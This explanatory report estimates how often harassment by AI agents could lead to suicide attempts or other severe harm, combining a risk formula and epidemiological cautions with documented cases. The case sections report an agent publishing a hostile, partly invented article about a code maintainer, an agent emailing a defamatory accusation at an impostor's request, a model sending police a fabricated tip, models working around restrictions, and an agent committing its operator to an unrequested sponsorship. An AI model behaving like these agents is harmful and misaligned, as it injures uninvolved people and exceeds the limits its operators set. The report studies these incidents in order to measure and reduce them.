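# Estimating the risk that harassment by AI agents causes suicide or other severe harm

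## How an AI agent can harm a person it has never met

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, by browsing, posting, sending messages or running programs, with limited human review. Companies and private individuals use agents to write code, handle customer requests and compile research. An agent can use the same abilities to look up a named person, publish accusations against them and message them repeatedly. Most people targeted this way will recover. A few may already be at high risk of suicide when the messages arrive, and strangers who believe an accusation may attack the person accused. These outcomes are rare, so they will barely change an average taken over everyone affected.

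### Agents, operators and developers

An agent works in a loop. Somebody writes a goal in ordinary language. Software passes the goal and a list of tools to a language model, which writes a request to use one of the tools, such as a web search. The software runs the search, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or something interrupts the loop.

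There is no settled boundary between an assistant and an agent. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening at Columbia, treats agency as a matter of degree. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 30 products, needed a cut-off and set four requirements. A product had to work with little oversight, though a person might still make the critical decisions. It had to break a broad goal into parts, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without help. It also had to handle vague instructions and have write access to a computer, so that it could change things as well as converse. Write access matters most for harassment, since a system without it cannot contact anybody.

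The operator (some writers say "owner" or "deployer") is the person or organisation that sets up and runs an agent. The developer is the company or group that builds the model or the agent software. The target is the person an agent attacks, accuses, exposes or repeatedly contacts, and usually has no dealings with the operator or developer.

Several parties may share the developer's role. For example, one company trains the model, another writes the agent software, and a hobbyist runs the result on a home computer. Staufer and colleagues found that individual developers often control only some of these parts and may not see how people use the finished agent. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which agents mix commercial and open models, run on free software already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and cannot be switched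 off by any central party. A developer estimating harm therefore has to decide early whose agents to count.

### What an agent can do that a chatbot cannot

A plain chatbot may harm the user it talks to, but it can harm an outsider only if that user does something with its output. In 2026, for example, the technology news site Ars Technica withdrew an article containing quotations that an AI system had made up, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported. People had to put those quotations into an article and publish it. An agent may be able to publish such material without a person's involvement.

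A malicious person might need days or weeks to research a target by going through their posts, photographs and videos. Sameer Hinduja of the Cyberbullying Research Center warned in 2023 that generative AI could gather the same information in minutes, and that automation would remove the time and effort that had limited harassment. This was a forecast, but the reasoning is sound, because few people bother with an attack that takes an evening's work. An agent with an email account and a blog can then publish what it found and write to the target, the target's employer or anyone else.

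An AI agent can also carry on while its operator is asleep. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to messaging, memory and a scheduler. By default, the software prompts the agent every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, to go through a checklist and act on whatever is outstanding. The agent can edit the checklist. For comparison, prosecutors charged a man with stalking after he allegedly called and texted a woman more than 40 times in just under two months (US Department of Justice, *Massachusetts Man Arrested for Cyberstalking*, 2026).

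The agents in the study did much less than this arithmetic allows. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the agents rarely used the scheduler to pursue goals by themselves. Even when their operators told them to act independently, they asked for instructions instead. The study dates from early 2026 and the software was buggy, so it is weak evidence about what later agents do.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and it recommends placing checkpoints according to how risky and how reversible an action is. A public accusation is hard to take back, so it seems an obvious place for a checkpoint. But the checkpoints that Staufer and colleagues describe for browser agents cover steps such as logins and payments. These protect the user but do little for a stranger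 the agent is writing about.

The target may not know that a machine is involved, in which case they cannot tell whom to ask to make it stop. Of the 30 products in the index, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, and six identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

### Three routes to a target

Matias (2026), a researcher who expects AI harassment to become more common, distinguishes directed from unintentional harassment. This report splits the unintentional kind in two, because an agent that attacks someone to get past an obstacle needs different safeguards from one that gets a fact wrong. The three routes to harm are therefore ordered harassment, unprompted attack and careless accusation.

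In ordered harassment, a human uses an agent to hurt the target. People already use AI for parts of the harassment campaigns they run themselves. WSB-TV's *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student* (2026) describes an alleged months-long campaign involving fake social media accounts, racist messages and AI-generated nude images. No agent appears in that case, but opening accounts and posting from them are the kinds of tasks people give to agents.

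Someone other than an agent's operator can get it to harm a third party. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner, told the agent that a man (invented for the test) was threatening people, and asked it to spread the word as widely as possible. The agent emailed its whole contact list and others beyond it. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and failed only because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. An agent in the same study had refused to forge the sender's address on an email, despite several rewordings of the request. A model may therefore refuse one form of abuse but carry out another that could do more damage, though these were single trials and can't show how often this happens.

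An unprompted attack begins when an agent doing an ordinary task meets a person who stands in its way and starts to pressure them. This appears to have happened to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib. After Shambaugh turned down an agent's code, the agent published a hostile article about him. Such an attack can happen without anyone wishing the target harm, but it is often difficult to establish afterwards that nobody did. 404 Media points out that much of the supposed agent activity on Moltbook was plainly human. An investigator who mistakes ordered harassment for an unprompted attack will try to fix the model's training when the problem was the operator.

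An AI agent can make a careless accusation without any hostility. In July 2026, a Claude model was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages as part of an automated exercise. It came upon a police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip went into the spam records and never reached an investigator. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) judges the real-world impact of this and similar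 cases minimal.

That judgement seems fair for this tip, which named nobody and so had no target. A tip that named someone might have sent detectives to the door of a person the agent had never contacted.

### Harassment and legitimate criticism

Agent-driven harassment means hostile, shaming or unwanted conduct by an agent toward a person, whether or not a human ordered it. The definition is based on conduct because the agent may have no motive. An article can be hostile in its wording and likely effect whether or not the software that produced it feels anything. A politely worded false accusation also counts, since the person it names still suffers the consequences.

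People can have good reasons to publish unwelcome things about each other, such as when a customer warns others about a builder or a reporter examines a mayor's expenses. An agent may help with either, and the subject's distress does not make the work harassment. Criticism addresses something the person did, usually in a role that affects other people, and relies on claims that somebody has checked. A harasser attacks the person instead, by guessing at their motives, bringing up their family, health or home address, making threats, or continuing after being asked to stop.

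Whether a message or article counts as harassment depends on more than its accuracy. An accurate account of someone's old conviction becomes harassment when an agent sends it to all of that person's neighbours. A newspaper story with an honest mistake is not harassment if the paper corrects it. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as a single critical article about a private person that is partly right and was published without any human reading it. One workable test is whether a responsible editor would have published the same material about that person.

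Reviewers will still disagree about some cases, which affects the estimate. A wide definition includes many mild incidents, which raises the count and lowers the average harm per incident. A developer who counts incidents with a wide definition but takes the harm per incident from studies of severe bullying will overestimate the total harm.

### Suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths

A severe outcome means that the target attempts suicide, dies by suicide, or suffers serious violence, which would normally come from other people. The Cyberbullying Research Center describes harassers who tried to provoke attacks on voice actors by posting synthetic clips of them, one of which included bigoted remarks and the actor's home address.

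Suicidal thoughts are serious, but they fall outside this definition and are far more common than the outcomes it covers. In the United States, more than ten million adults a year report having seriously considered suicide, well over a million report an attempt, and about fifty thousand people die. Researchers often study suicidal thoughts because there are enough cases to count. Findings about thoughts do not carry over directly to deaths, because most people who think about suicide never attempt it, and most who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

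Suicide has no single cause. Mental and physical illness, earlier attempts, alcohol, bereavement, debt and isolation can all contribute, often several at once, while treatment and the support of other people lower the risk. Harassment may add to such a load. Whether it made the difference in a particular death is usually impossible to know, which is why estimates compare groups of people. (Anyone in distress can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, at any hour.)

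### Why the average misleads

Baseline risk is the chance that a person would have a severe outcome in a given period without the harassment. Relative risk is the probability of the outcome among people who experienced the harassment, divided by the probability among people who did not. A relative risk of 2 means the probability is twice as high, but a developer needs to know the baseline to judge how large that increase is.

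Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents harass 10,000 people. The baseline risk of a suicide attempt in the next year is 1 in 1,000 for 9,900 of them and 1 in 10 for the other 100. Without harassment, we would expect about 20 attempts, ten from each group. If harassment doubles everyone's risk, we would expect about 40. The average risk would rise only from 0.2% to 0.4%, but there would be about 20 additional attempts, half of them among the 1% of targets at high risk. A developer who followed up 50 randomly chosen targets would have about a four in five chance of seeing no attempts, and might conclude that the harassment was harmless.

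Tail risk is the chance of rare outcomes far worse than the typical one, such as the 20 additional attempts. The risk grows with the number of tasks agents perform. An agent that harasses someone once in a million tasks looks very safe to the person who runs it, but a developer whose agents perform a billion tasks a year should expect them to harass a thousand people.

The developer needs to know how many severe outcomes to expect beyond those that would have happened anyway, how uncertain that number is, and what would lower it. Much of the uncertainty comes from the number of targets, for which there may be no good record. In November 2026, Matias was still asking publicly whether anyone was collecting examples.

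## Writing the risk as a chain of quantities

A developer first has to decide which outcome to count, over what period and among which people. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the same AI system can look safe when a company states the chance of harm per interaction and risky when it states the chance per year. They call it "risk hacking" when a company chooses whichever interpretation suits it.

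In most of what follows, the outcome is a suicide attempt, the period is the 12 months after the harassment starts, and the population is everyone a developer's agents harass in one calendar year. An attempt means that someone harmed themselves with any intent to die and survived, as defined in *About Suicide Prevention* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). If harassment in December leads to an attempt in January, the attempt counts toward the year of the harassment.

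### The formula

The expected number of extra severe outcomes, L, is:

L = N × h × [sum over groups g of w_g × b_g × (RR_g − 1)] × (1 + c)

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| N | how much the agents run | agent-years (one agent for a year, or twelve for a month each) |
| h | how many people an agent harasses | targets per agent-year |
| w_g | share of targets who belong to group g | fraction; the shares add up to 1 |
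| b_g | baseline risk in group g | probability over the chosen period |
| RR_g | causal relative risk in group g, at the dose it receives | ratio |
| c | further outcomes through contagion for each direct one | ratio |

The dose is how much harassment a person receives, measured by its frequency, duration, number of attackers and publicity. Contagion is a rise in suicides after people learn of another person's suicide. Multiplying N by h gives the number of targets. Inside the brackets, b_g is a person's risk without the harassment and b_g × RR_g is their risk with it, so the extra risk is b_g × (RR_g − 1). The sum is the average extra risk per target.

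In the earlier invented example, 1% of targets had a baseline risk of 1 in 10 and the rest had a risk of 1 in 1,000. If 100,000 agents run for a year and each harasses 0.1 people on average, there are 10,000 targets. If harassment doubles each target's risk, the sum is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00199, which gives 19.9 extra attempts. If contagion adds one more attempt for every 20, L is 20.9.

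The formula sums over groups because the same behaviour by an AI system can do more severe harm to some groups than to others, a general point made in *CENTRY* (2026). Suppose that harassment triples the risk in the vulnerable group and raises it by half in everyone else. The formula then gives about 25 extra attempts before accounting for contagion. A developer who averaged the baselines and the relative risks over all targets before multiplying would get about 10.

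Other fields use similar formulas. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often somebody sets off a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to finish, and how much harm results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same factors and subtracts the harm that would happen without AI. Both teams worked mainly on cyberattacks. The sum over groups comes from epidemiology. For example, *The fraction of cancer attributable to modifiable risk factors* multiplies the share of the population at each level of exposure by the relative risk minus one, and adds up the results.

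The relative risk has to be causal. People who attract harassment may already be more isolated or depressed than others, and would then attempt suicide more often even if nobody harassed them. A simple comparison of harassed and unharassed people assumes that every other cause has the same effect in both groups, as *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution* points out. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, examine the bias when this assumption is false.

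L compares harassment by an agent to a baseline of no harassment. That seems the right comparison for unprompted attacks and careless accusations. In ordered harassment, though, some operators would have attacked the target by hand if they had no agent. A developer who wants to know how much harm the agents added should subtract the harm those operators would have done anyway.

### The chance of at least one event

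L is an average, so it can be less than one. If L is 0.1, the agents of ten developers in the same position would cause one extra outcome in total, on average. The chance that a given developer's agents cause at least one extra outcome is 1 − exp(−L), where exp(−L) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −L.

Suppose there are n targets and each has an extra risk of L/n. The chance that none of them has an extra outcome is (1 − L/n)^n, which is very close to exp(−L) when n is large, so the chance of at least one extra outcome is about 1 − exp(−L). This is 9.5% for L = 0.1, 63% for L = 1, and 95% for L = 3. The approximation still holds if the targets have different risks, as long as each extra risk is small and the outcomes are independent.

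Outcomes caused by contagion are not independent, because they happen only if there is a first outcome. A developer should therefore leave out the factor (1 + c) when calculating the chance of at least one event. For example, if L is 0.15 and c is 0.5, the expected number of direct outcomes is 0.1 and the chance is 9.5%. Using 0.15 would overstate the chance as 13.9%.

### Which outcome to count

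Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that few studies can measure what affects them. Gonzalez-Alvarez, Talamo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27,102 adults about suicidal thoughts and attempts for *Suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among adults in Germany*, which also gives the official suicide rate. The last column below shows roughly how many harassed people, and how many others for comparison, a one-year study would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of each outcome at the 5% significance level.

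| Outcome | Share of people in a year | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 6.0% | about 350 |
| Suicide attempt | 0.6% | about 3,900 |
| Death by suicide | 0.0124% | about 190,000 |

Researchers are unlikely to find 190,000 people whom AI agents have harassed and follow them for a year. Clinical trials have the same difficulty. *Looking to the Future*, a review of suicide research, reports that almost all randomised trials have been too small to detect a change in suicides and have at best used suicide attempts as their main outcome. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* found only one study that reported deaths. Nobody in either of that study's groups died during the 12 months, so the result cannot show whether the treatment works.

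*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies to measure how well suicidal thoughts predict suicide. In the studies that followed people over time, 1.7% of those with suicidal thoughts died by suicide over an average of about nine years. Outside psychiatric settings, the figure was 0.3%. About 60% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed earlier, though some may have hidden them or developed them later.

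Suicide attempts are a compromise because they are serious in themselves and just common enough for a large study to count. The German survey found 114 people who had attempted suicide in the past year, too few to give reliable figures by age or income.

It seems best to calculate L for suicide attempts and to give deaths separately, as a rougher figure with its own baseline and relative risk, because no fixed ratio converts attempts into deaths. CDC's figures for the United States in 2024 imply about 45 adults who attempted suicide for every death, and Gonzalez-Alvarez and colleagues put the German ratio at roughly 30 to 50. The ratio also differs between groups. German women are more likely than men to have ever attempted suicide, but men are much more likely to die by it. Serious violence against the target also needs a separate calculation, since different factors affect its likelihood.

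### Errors from mixing outcomes and periods

Lifetime figures are too high to use as the baseline for a 12-month estimate. In the German survey, 4.8% of adults had attempted suicide at some point in their lives, eight times the share who had done so in the past year, so using 4.8% would make the estimate of attempts eight times too high. Using the 18.0% who had ever had suicidal thoughts would make the estimate 30 times too high for attempts and about 1,450 times too high for deaths.

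Dividing a lifetime figure by the number of years people have lived does not solve the problem, because attempts are more common among the young and some people make several. People also forget attempts or stop reporting them. Gonzalez-Alvarez and colleagues cite a study in which a third of participants who had disclosed an attempt no longer reported it when asked again.

A mismatch between the baseline and the relative risk is harder to spot. Suppose a developer takes the baseline for deaths from official statistics and the relative risk from a survey about suicidal thoughts. The units are fine and the answer looks reasonable, but it is right only if harassment raises deaths in the same proportion as thoughts. A similar problem can arise with studies of "suicidality", a combined measure of suicidal thoughts and behaviour whose content varies between studies. Thoughts usually make up most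 of it because they are much more common than attempts.

The contagion term, c, must also count the same outcome as L. If L counts attempts, c must be the number of further attempts per direct attempt. Research on how many deaths follow a widely reported death does not measure this.

### Turning an odds ratio into a relative risk

The formula needs a relative risk, but many studies report an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. An odds ratio is the odds among exposed people divided by the odds among unexposed people. Logistic regression, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes, produces odds ratios directly. Grant (2014), in *Converting an odds ratio to a range of plausible relative risks*, gives the conversion:

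RR = OR / (1 − p + p × OR)

Here p is the baseline risk. For an odds ratio of 2.57 and a baseline risk of 5%, the denominator is 0.95 + 0.1285 = 1.0785, and the relative risk is about 2.38.

The odds ratio and the relative risk are nearly the same when an outcome is rare, because p is close to zero, but the odds ratio is further from 1 than the relative risk when the outcome is common. Grant's example is a trial in which 38% of hospital patients quit smoking with systematic support and 17% quit with usual care. The relative risk was 2.28 and the odds ratio was 3.06. Anyone who read the odds ratio as a relative risk would think the support had tripled the patients' chances of quitting.

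The same thing happens with suicidal thoughts. At the German lifetime figure of 18%, an odds ratio of 2.57 is a relative risk of only 2.00. The formula uses the relative risk minus one, so putting in 2.57 would overstate the number of extra cases by more than half. *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio* gives the common rule that an odds ratio is close enough to the relative risk if the outcome affects no more than 10% of people. That limit is too high here, because even at a baseline of 10%, an odds ratio of 2.57 would overstate the extra cases by 29%. The error is negligible for suicide attempts in the general population, where the rate is 0.6% a year.

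A developer should convert the odds ratio to a relative risk separately for each group. In a very vulnerable group with a baseline of 40%, treating the odds ratio of 2.57 as a relative risk would give a 103% probability of an attempt, which is impossible. The correct relative risk is 1.58, which gives a probability of 63%.

The baseline often has to come from another source. Case-control studies choose participants by whether they had the outcome, so the share of cases in the study doesn't measure the risk in the population. Grant recommends trying a range of plausible baselines and reporting the resulting range of relative risks. The converted relative risk can still be too high if the study adjusted its odds ratio for other factors, the outcome is common, and the risk varies widely among unexposed people.

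### When the terms depend on each other

The share of targets in each group, w_g, has to be the share among the people whom agents harass. It is easy to use the share in the general public by mistake, and the two may differ. An agent that researches people may come across posts about a breakdown or a bereavement, and an operator who wants to hurt somebody may look for such posts. In the example with 10,000 targets and a doubled risk, vulnerable people were 1% of the targets. If they were 5%, there would be about 60 extra attempts instead of 20, with the same number of targets and the same effect on each person.

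Anterola and colleagues point out that a product of probabilities is exact if each one is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened, but they admit that their own model neglects correlation between stages. In the harassment formula, RR_g should therefore reflect the dose that group g actually receives. Vulnerable people may get more messages than others, for example because they reply. A relative risk estimated from people who got a few messages would then be too low for them.

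The number of targets per agent can also be related to how badly each target suffers. An average of 0.1 targets per agent-year could mean that every agent occasionally makes a careless accusation, or that 1% of agents harass ten people each on their operators' orders while the rest harass nobody. The ordered attacks are likely to be longer and more personal. To account for this, a developer can calculate L separately for ordered harassment, unprompted attacks and careless accusations, and add the results.

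Several agents can also attack the same person. If ten agents attack one maintainer, a developer who counts incidents will record ten targets with a small dose each, instead of the one target with a large dose that the formula requires.

Splitting the estimate into smaller parts helps with all of these problems, but only up to a point. Murray and colleagues found that experts can estimate small steps more easily than large ones. But if the experts imagine a different scenario at each step, the combined number may not describe anything that could happen. Data on AI harassment are scarce, so a developer can probably justify no more than two or three risk groups for each kind of harassment.

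## Recorded cases of agents acting against people

The most direct estimate of h, the number of people an agent harasses in a year of running, would divide the number of real incidents by the number of agent-years, but the known cases are too few and too poorly documented for that. They still show how an agent comes to attack or accuse somebody, and which kinds of cases a count would miss.

### The matplotlib case

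Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. After AI agents submitted a surge of poor code, the maintainers began to require that every new contribution involve a human who understood the code. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

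The agent responded with an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog, with Shambaugh's name in the title. According to Shambaugh's site, The Shamblog, the agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions to support a charge of hypocrisy and had searched the web for personal information. In the article, the agent blamed the rejection on insecurity and prejudice against AI, and it presented invented details as facts. A second post listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons from the dispute.

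The agent submitted the code, posted the attack and later apologized, all within 59 hours of continuous activity. The attack stayed online after the apology. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and has not explained why. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, its account on GitHub, where the maintainers manage their code, became inactive.

The operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes, check for replies and blog frequently about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They deny ordering the article or reading it before publication. When the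 agent told them about the angry reactions, the operator replied only that it should act more professionally.

The agent therefore had a place to publish, a standing instruction to publish often, and an operator who did not want questions. Shapira and colleagues judged that the agents in their study could carry out tasks such as sending email but could not reliably recognise when to hand a decision to their owner. If this agent had the same limitation, the operator had removed the only other check on what it published by discouraging questions.

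The operator also published the agent's personality file, a text that the OpenClaw software adds to the model's input at every turn. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, push back when right and champion free speech. It also had a rule against being an asshole or leaking private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. A developer who screened personality files for malicious instructions would probably have approved this one.

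The agent could read and edit the file. The operator does not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared, or whether the agent added them.

### How much the agent did by itself

In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent.

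Much of the evidence for the first explanation concerns speed and style. The agent researched and wrote two posts of roughly 1,000 words each faster than a person could have by hand, and the posts have many habits typical of AI writing. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes, rambles more and uses a different kind of apostrophe. The agent's comments on GitHub also indicate that the operator corrected it only afterwards. Shambaugh adds that there was little reason to expect the article to go viral, and that a troll would be unlikely to have apologised and left everyone else alone.

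The 20% reflects how little outsiders can check. They can see what the agent did on GitHub but have no other logs. The operator is anonymous, could have sent the agent messages at any point in the 59 hours, and may have made up the personality file. The operator also waited six days to come forward and then gave what Shambaugh considers a half-hearted apology, which does not suggest regret over an accident. Within an hour or two of the story spreading widely, somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent. That would be a motive for staging the attack, although Shambaugh suspects unrelated opportunists.

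Shambaugh's reasons for the remaining 5% are that nothing like this had happened before and that people pose as agents. A study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans were behind 54% of the activity on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that human operators can post there by running a program themselves.

The article's speed and style make it unlikely that a person typed it, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a person ordered it, because an agent told to attack Shambaugh would have written just as fast and in the same style. Shambaugh points out that the personality file the operator shared matches one on the agent's blog, but the operator could also post to that blog, so the file is weaker evidence than it seems. One reader of Shambaugh's account argued that the article departed so far from the blog's usual tone that a human must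 have steered it. An undirected attack still seems the most likely explanation, but 75% may be a little high.

A developer who accepts Shambaugh's odds can count the case as 0.75 of an unprompted attack and 0.2 of a case of harassment that a person ordered.

### The false homicide tip

The evidence about the agent's role is much better in the Philadelphia case, because Anthropic was running its own model, Claude Haiku 4.5. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, while making up tasks to perform on random web pages, the model sent the police a tip it had invented about an unsolved homicide. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

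Anthropic's instructions did not rule out sending forms, but they did forbid the model to "submit anything destructive", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). That might have covered a false tip, but only if the model classified a short, polite message as destructive. Such a rule works for deleting files, where the damage is obvious, but the damage from a false statement is harder to judge because it depends on who reads it and what they do next.

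According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic believes that the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, which is plausible given the task. Most of the other incidents in the same disclosure were what the company calls persistence, in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another case involving forms, in which a model submitted them to a government website when it should have stopped just before doing so.

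Officials have not explained why the tip went to spam, so it is unclear whether a more detailed tip would have gone there too. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after the event. The police say the company told them on October 7, while Anthropic's report gives October 8. Anthropic published the case on October 9. The police, who found the tip in their records only after Anthropic's call, called the delay unacceptable.

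Suppose the model had instead found a page that mentioned a witness or a former suspect, and had put that person's name in the form. Police normally need more than an anonymous tip to arrest someone, but they can question the person, their neighbours and their employer on much less. Word of the visit might spread, and somebody close to the victim might act against the person without waiting for evidence. If Anthropic had taken as long to find the mistake, the person would have been under suspicion for up to 81 days before anyone could tell the police that the model had made up the accusation. Someone already at high risk of suicide could be in serious danger during that time, even if the police eventually cleared them.

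The estimate should count this case as a near miss rather than as harassment, because the tip had no target. To use it, a developer would need to know how many pages the exercise covered and how many had forms that could be used to submit an accusation. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in its own tests.

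### Other reports

The defamation case in the study by Shapira and colleagues shows that an agent can spread an accusation widely on the word of an impostor. A single failure is enough to prove that a weakness exists, as Shapira and colleagues point out. But the study cannot show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail, and humans initiated most of what the agents did.

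Anthropic's experiments with an agent that ran office vending machines produced another near miss. In *When AI Tries to contact the FBI*, the pseudonymous blogger HelixCipher describes how the agent kept seeing a $2 charge and drafted an urgent complaint to the FBI's cybercrime division, but never sent it. The account is second-hand, but it is plausible that an agent would treat a routine billing problem as a crime, and this one had the means to write to outsiders.

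A reader who commented on Shambaugh's account described harassment much closer to what people fear. They said that a stalker had programmed 300 bots with the commenter's personal information to send them insults, that the police and the websites had not helped, and that they had deleted a social media page to escape. Nobody has verified this. The bots may have been simple scripts that repeated prepared messages, rather than agents.

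| Case | Route | Real target | How certain is the agent's role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article about Shambaugh | Probably an unprompted attack | Yes | Likely, but partly dependent on an anonymous operator's word |
| Stalker's 300 bots | Ordered harassment | Yes, by the target's own account | Unknown |
| Defamatory emails in *Agents of Chaos* | Ordered harassment, by an impostor | No, an invented man | Certain |
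| False homicide tip | Careless accusation | No, the tip named nobody | Certain |
| Draft complaint to the FBI | Careless accusation | No, the agent never sent it | Probable, from a second-hand account |

The agent's role is certain only in the cases without a real target. These cases were tests, and the companies and researchers who ran them have logs of what happened. A person under attack sees the messages but not the instructions behind them.

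Other well-known incidents from 2026, such as the break-ins at three organisations by Claude models during cybersecurity tests, do not belong in the table because they harmed organisations rather than people. The alleged campaign against a college student in Georgia did target a person, but the harasser appears to have used AI to make images and then carried out the harassment personally. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a proposal for tracing agents, lists harassment of a former partner and blackmail of a former employer only as things a malicious operator could do with an agent, so they do not add to the count either.

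### Whether these are only bugs or human misuse

Fortune (2026) quotes a speaker on a BBC programme who warned that talk of agents "going rogue" is risky, and who said of an Anthropic incident that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". On this view, the false tip was the result of a badly specified test, and the attack on Shambaugh was an irresponsible person's fault. Calling either one agent harassment would then wrongly attribute a motive to software and excuse the people responsible.

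This is largely right about the false tip. Anthropic told a model to perform made-up tasks on real websites, and the model did so. It is less convincing for the matplotlib case, at least if the operator's account is true. The operator reports telling the agent to reply to comments and write a blog, and neither instruction requires attacking anyone. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes the operator as authorising an open-ended goal and a way of communicating, with no human reviewing the claims the agent published.

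The same paper discusses a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. By morning, the agent had agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. This is another example of an agent going beyond its instructions when dealing with outsiders, with no sign that anyone wanted it to. It was not harassment, because the main person harmed was the operator.

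The estimate counts what agents do, regardless of motive. Whether the cause was a bug, a careless operator or a malicious one matters mainly for choosing a remedy. The objection would lower h only if many apparent agents were people typing, which is a real possibility for incidents on Moltbook.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

No register of these cases seems to exist. Matias (2026) was asking for examples on social media on November 14, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh. General databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out in *Scheming in the wild* that these databases rely heavily on news reports, which favour stories that are new, emotional or involve a death, and that an entry can take months to appear. The OECD's monitor has a page on the Claude break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting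 Safety Overhaul* (2026), with an AI-written summary. Such a system can find an incident in which a large company harmed three organisations much more easily than one in which a private person gets abusive messages from an unknown account.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations that people had shared on X and found 698 incidents in which a system appeared to pursue aims its user did not want, or to hide what it was doing. They found the posts by searching for words associated with such behaviour, and people tend to share a conversation because something went wrong in it, so the ratio of incidents to transcripts, about 0.4%, does not measure how often AI systems misbehave.

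The method would also miss most harassment, because the operator has the transcript and the target does not. An operator who ordered an attack is unlikely to publish the transcript, and one whose agent attacked unprompted may never read it. The study's results are still a reason to distrust old figures, since monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold.

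Companies know about more cases than they publish, or could at least find more in their logs. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, but it will choose the criteria for what to report and when. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a laboratory that studies AI oversight, welcomed the October disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

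Even a well-intentioned company may see only part of a case. The operator in the matplotlib case switched between models from several providers, so none of them could see everything the agent was doing. To help trace an agent to its owner, *Who Owns This Agent?* suggests planting a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. This method might identify more operators, but someone first has to notice the harassment and suspect an agent.

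The number of agents is as uncertain as the number of attacks. Moltbook gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. If all of them ran for a month, the one well-documented attack would imply a rate of one target per 217,000 agent-years. But some registrations may not correspond to separate running agents. If only 200,000 agents were running, the rate would be one per 17,000 agent-years. If only one attack in a thousand also became public, it would be one per 17 agent-years. The highest and lowest of these rates differ by a factor of about 13,000, and the available records don't rule out either. Chance adds more uncertainty, because a single observed case is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6.

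Public cases are also probably not typical in how much harm they do. Shambaugh had a blog, understood how the agent worked, and wrote four detailed posts about the attack. Shambaugh wrote "I can handle a blog post", but warned that the same treatment could be far worse for someone with a secret to hide. Another target might have believed that a real person hated them, or been too ashamed to mention the article to anyone. The commenter with the 300 bots deleted a page in response, which also removes evidence.

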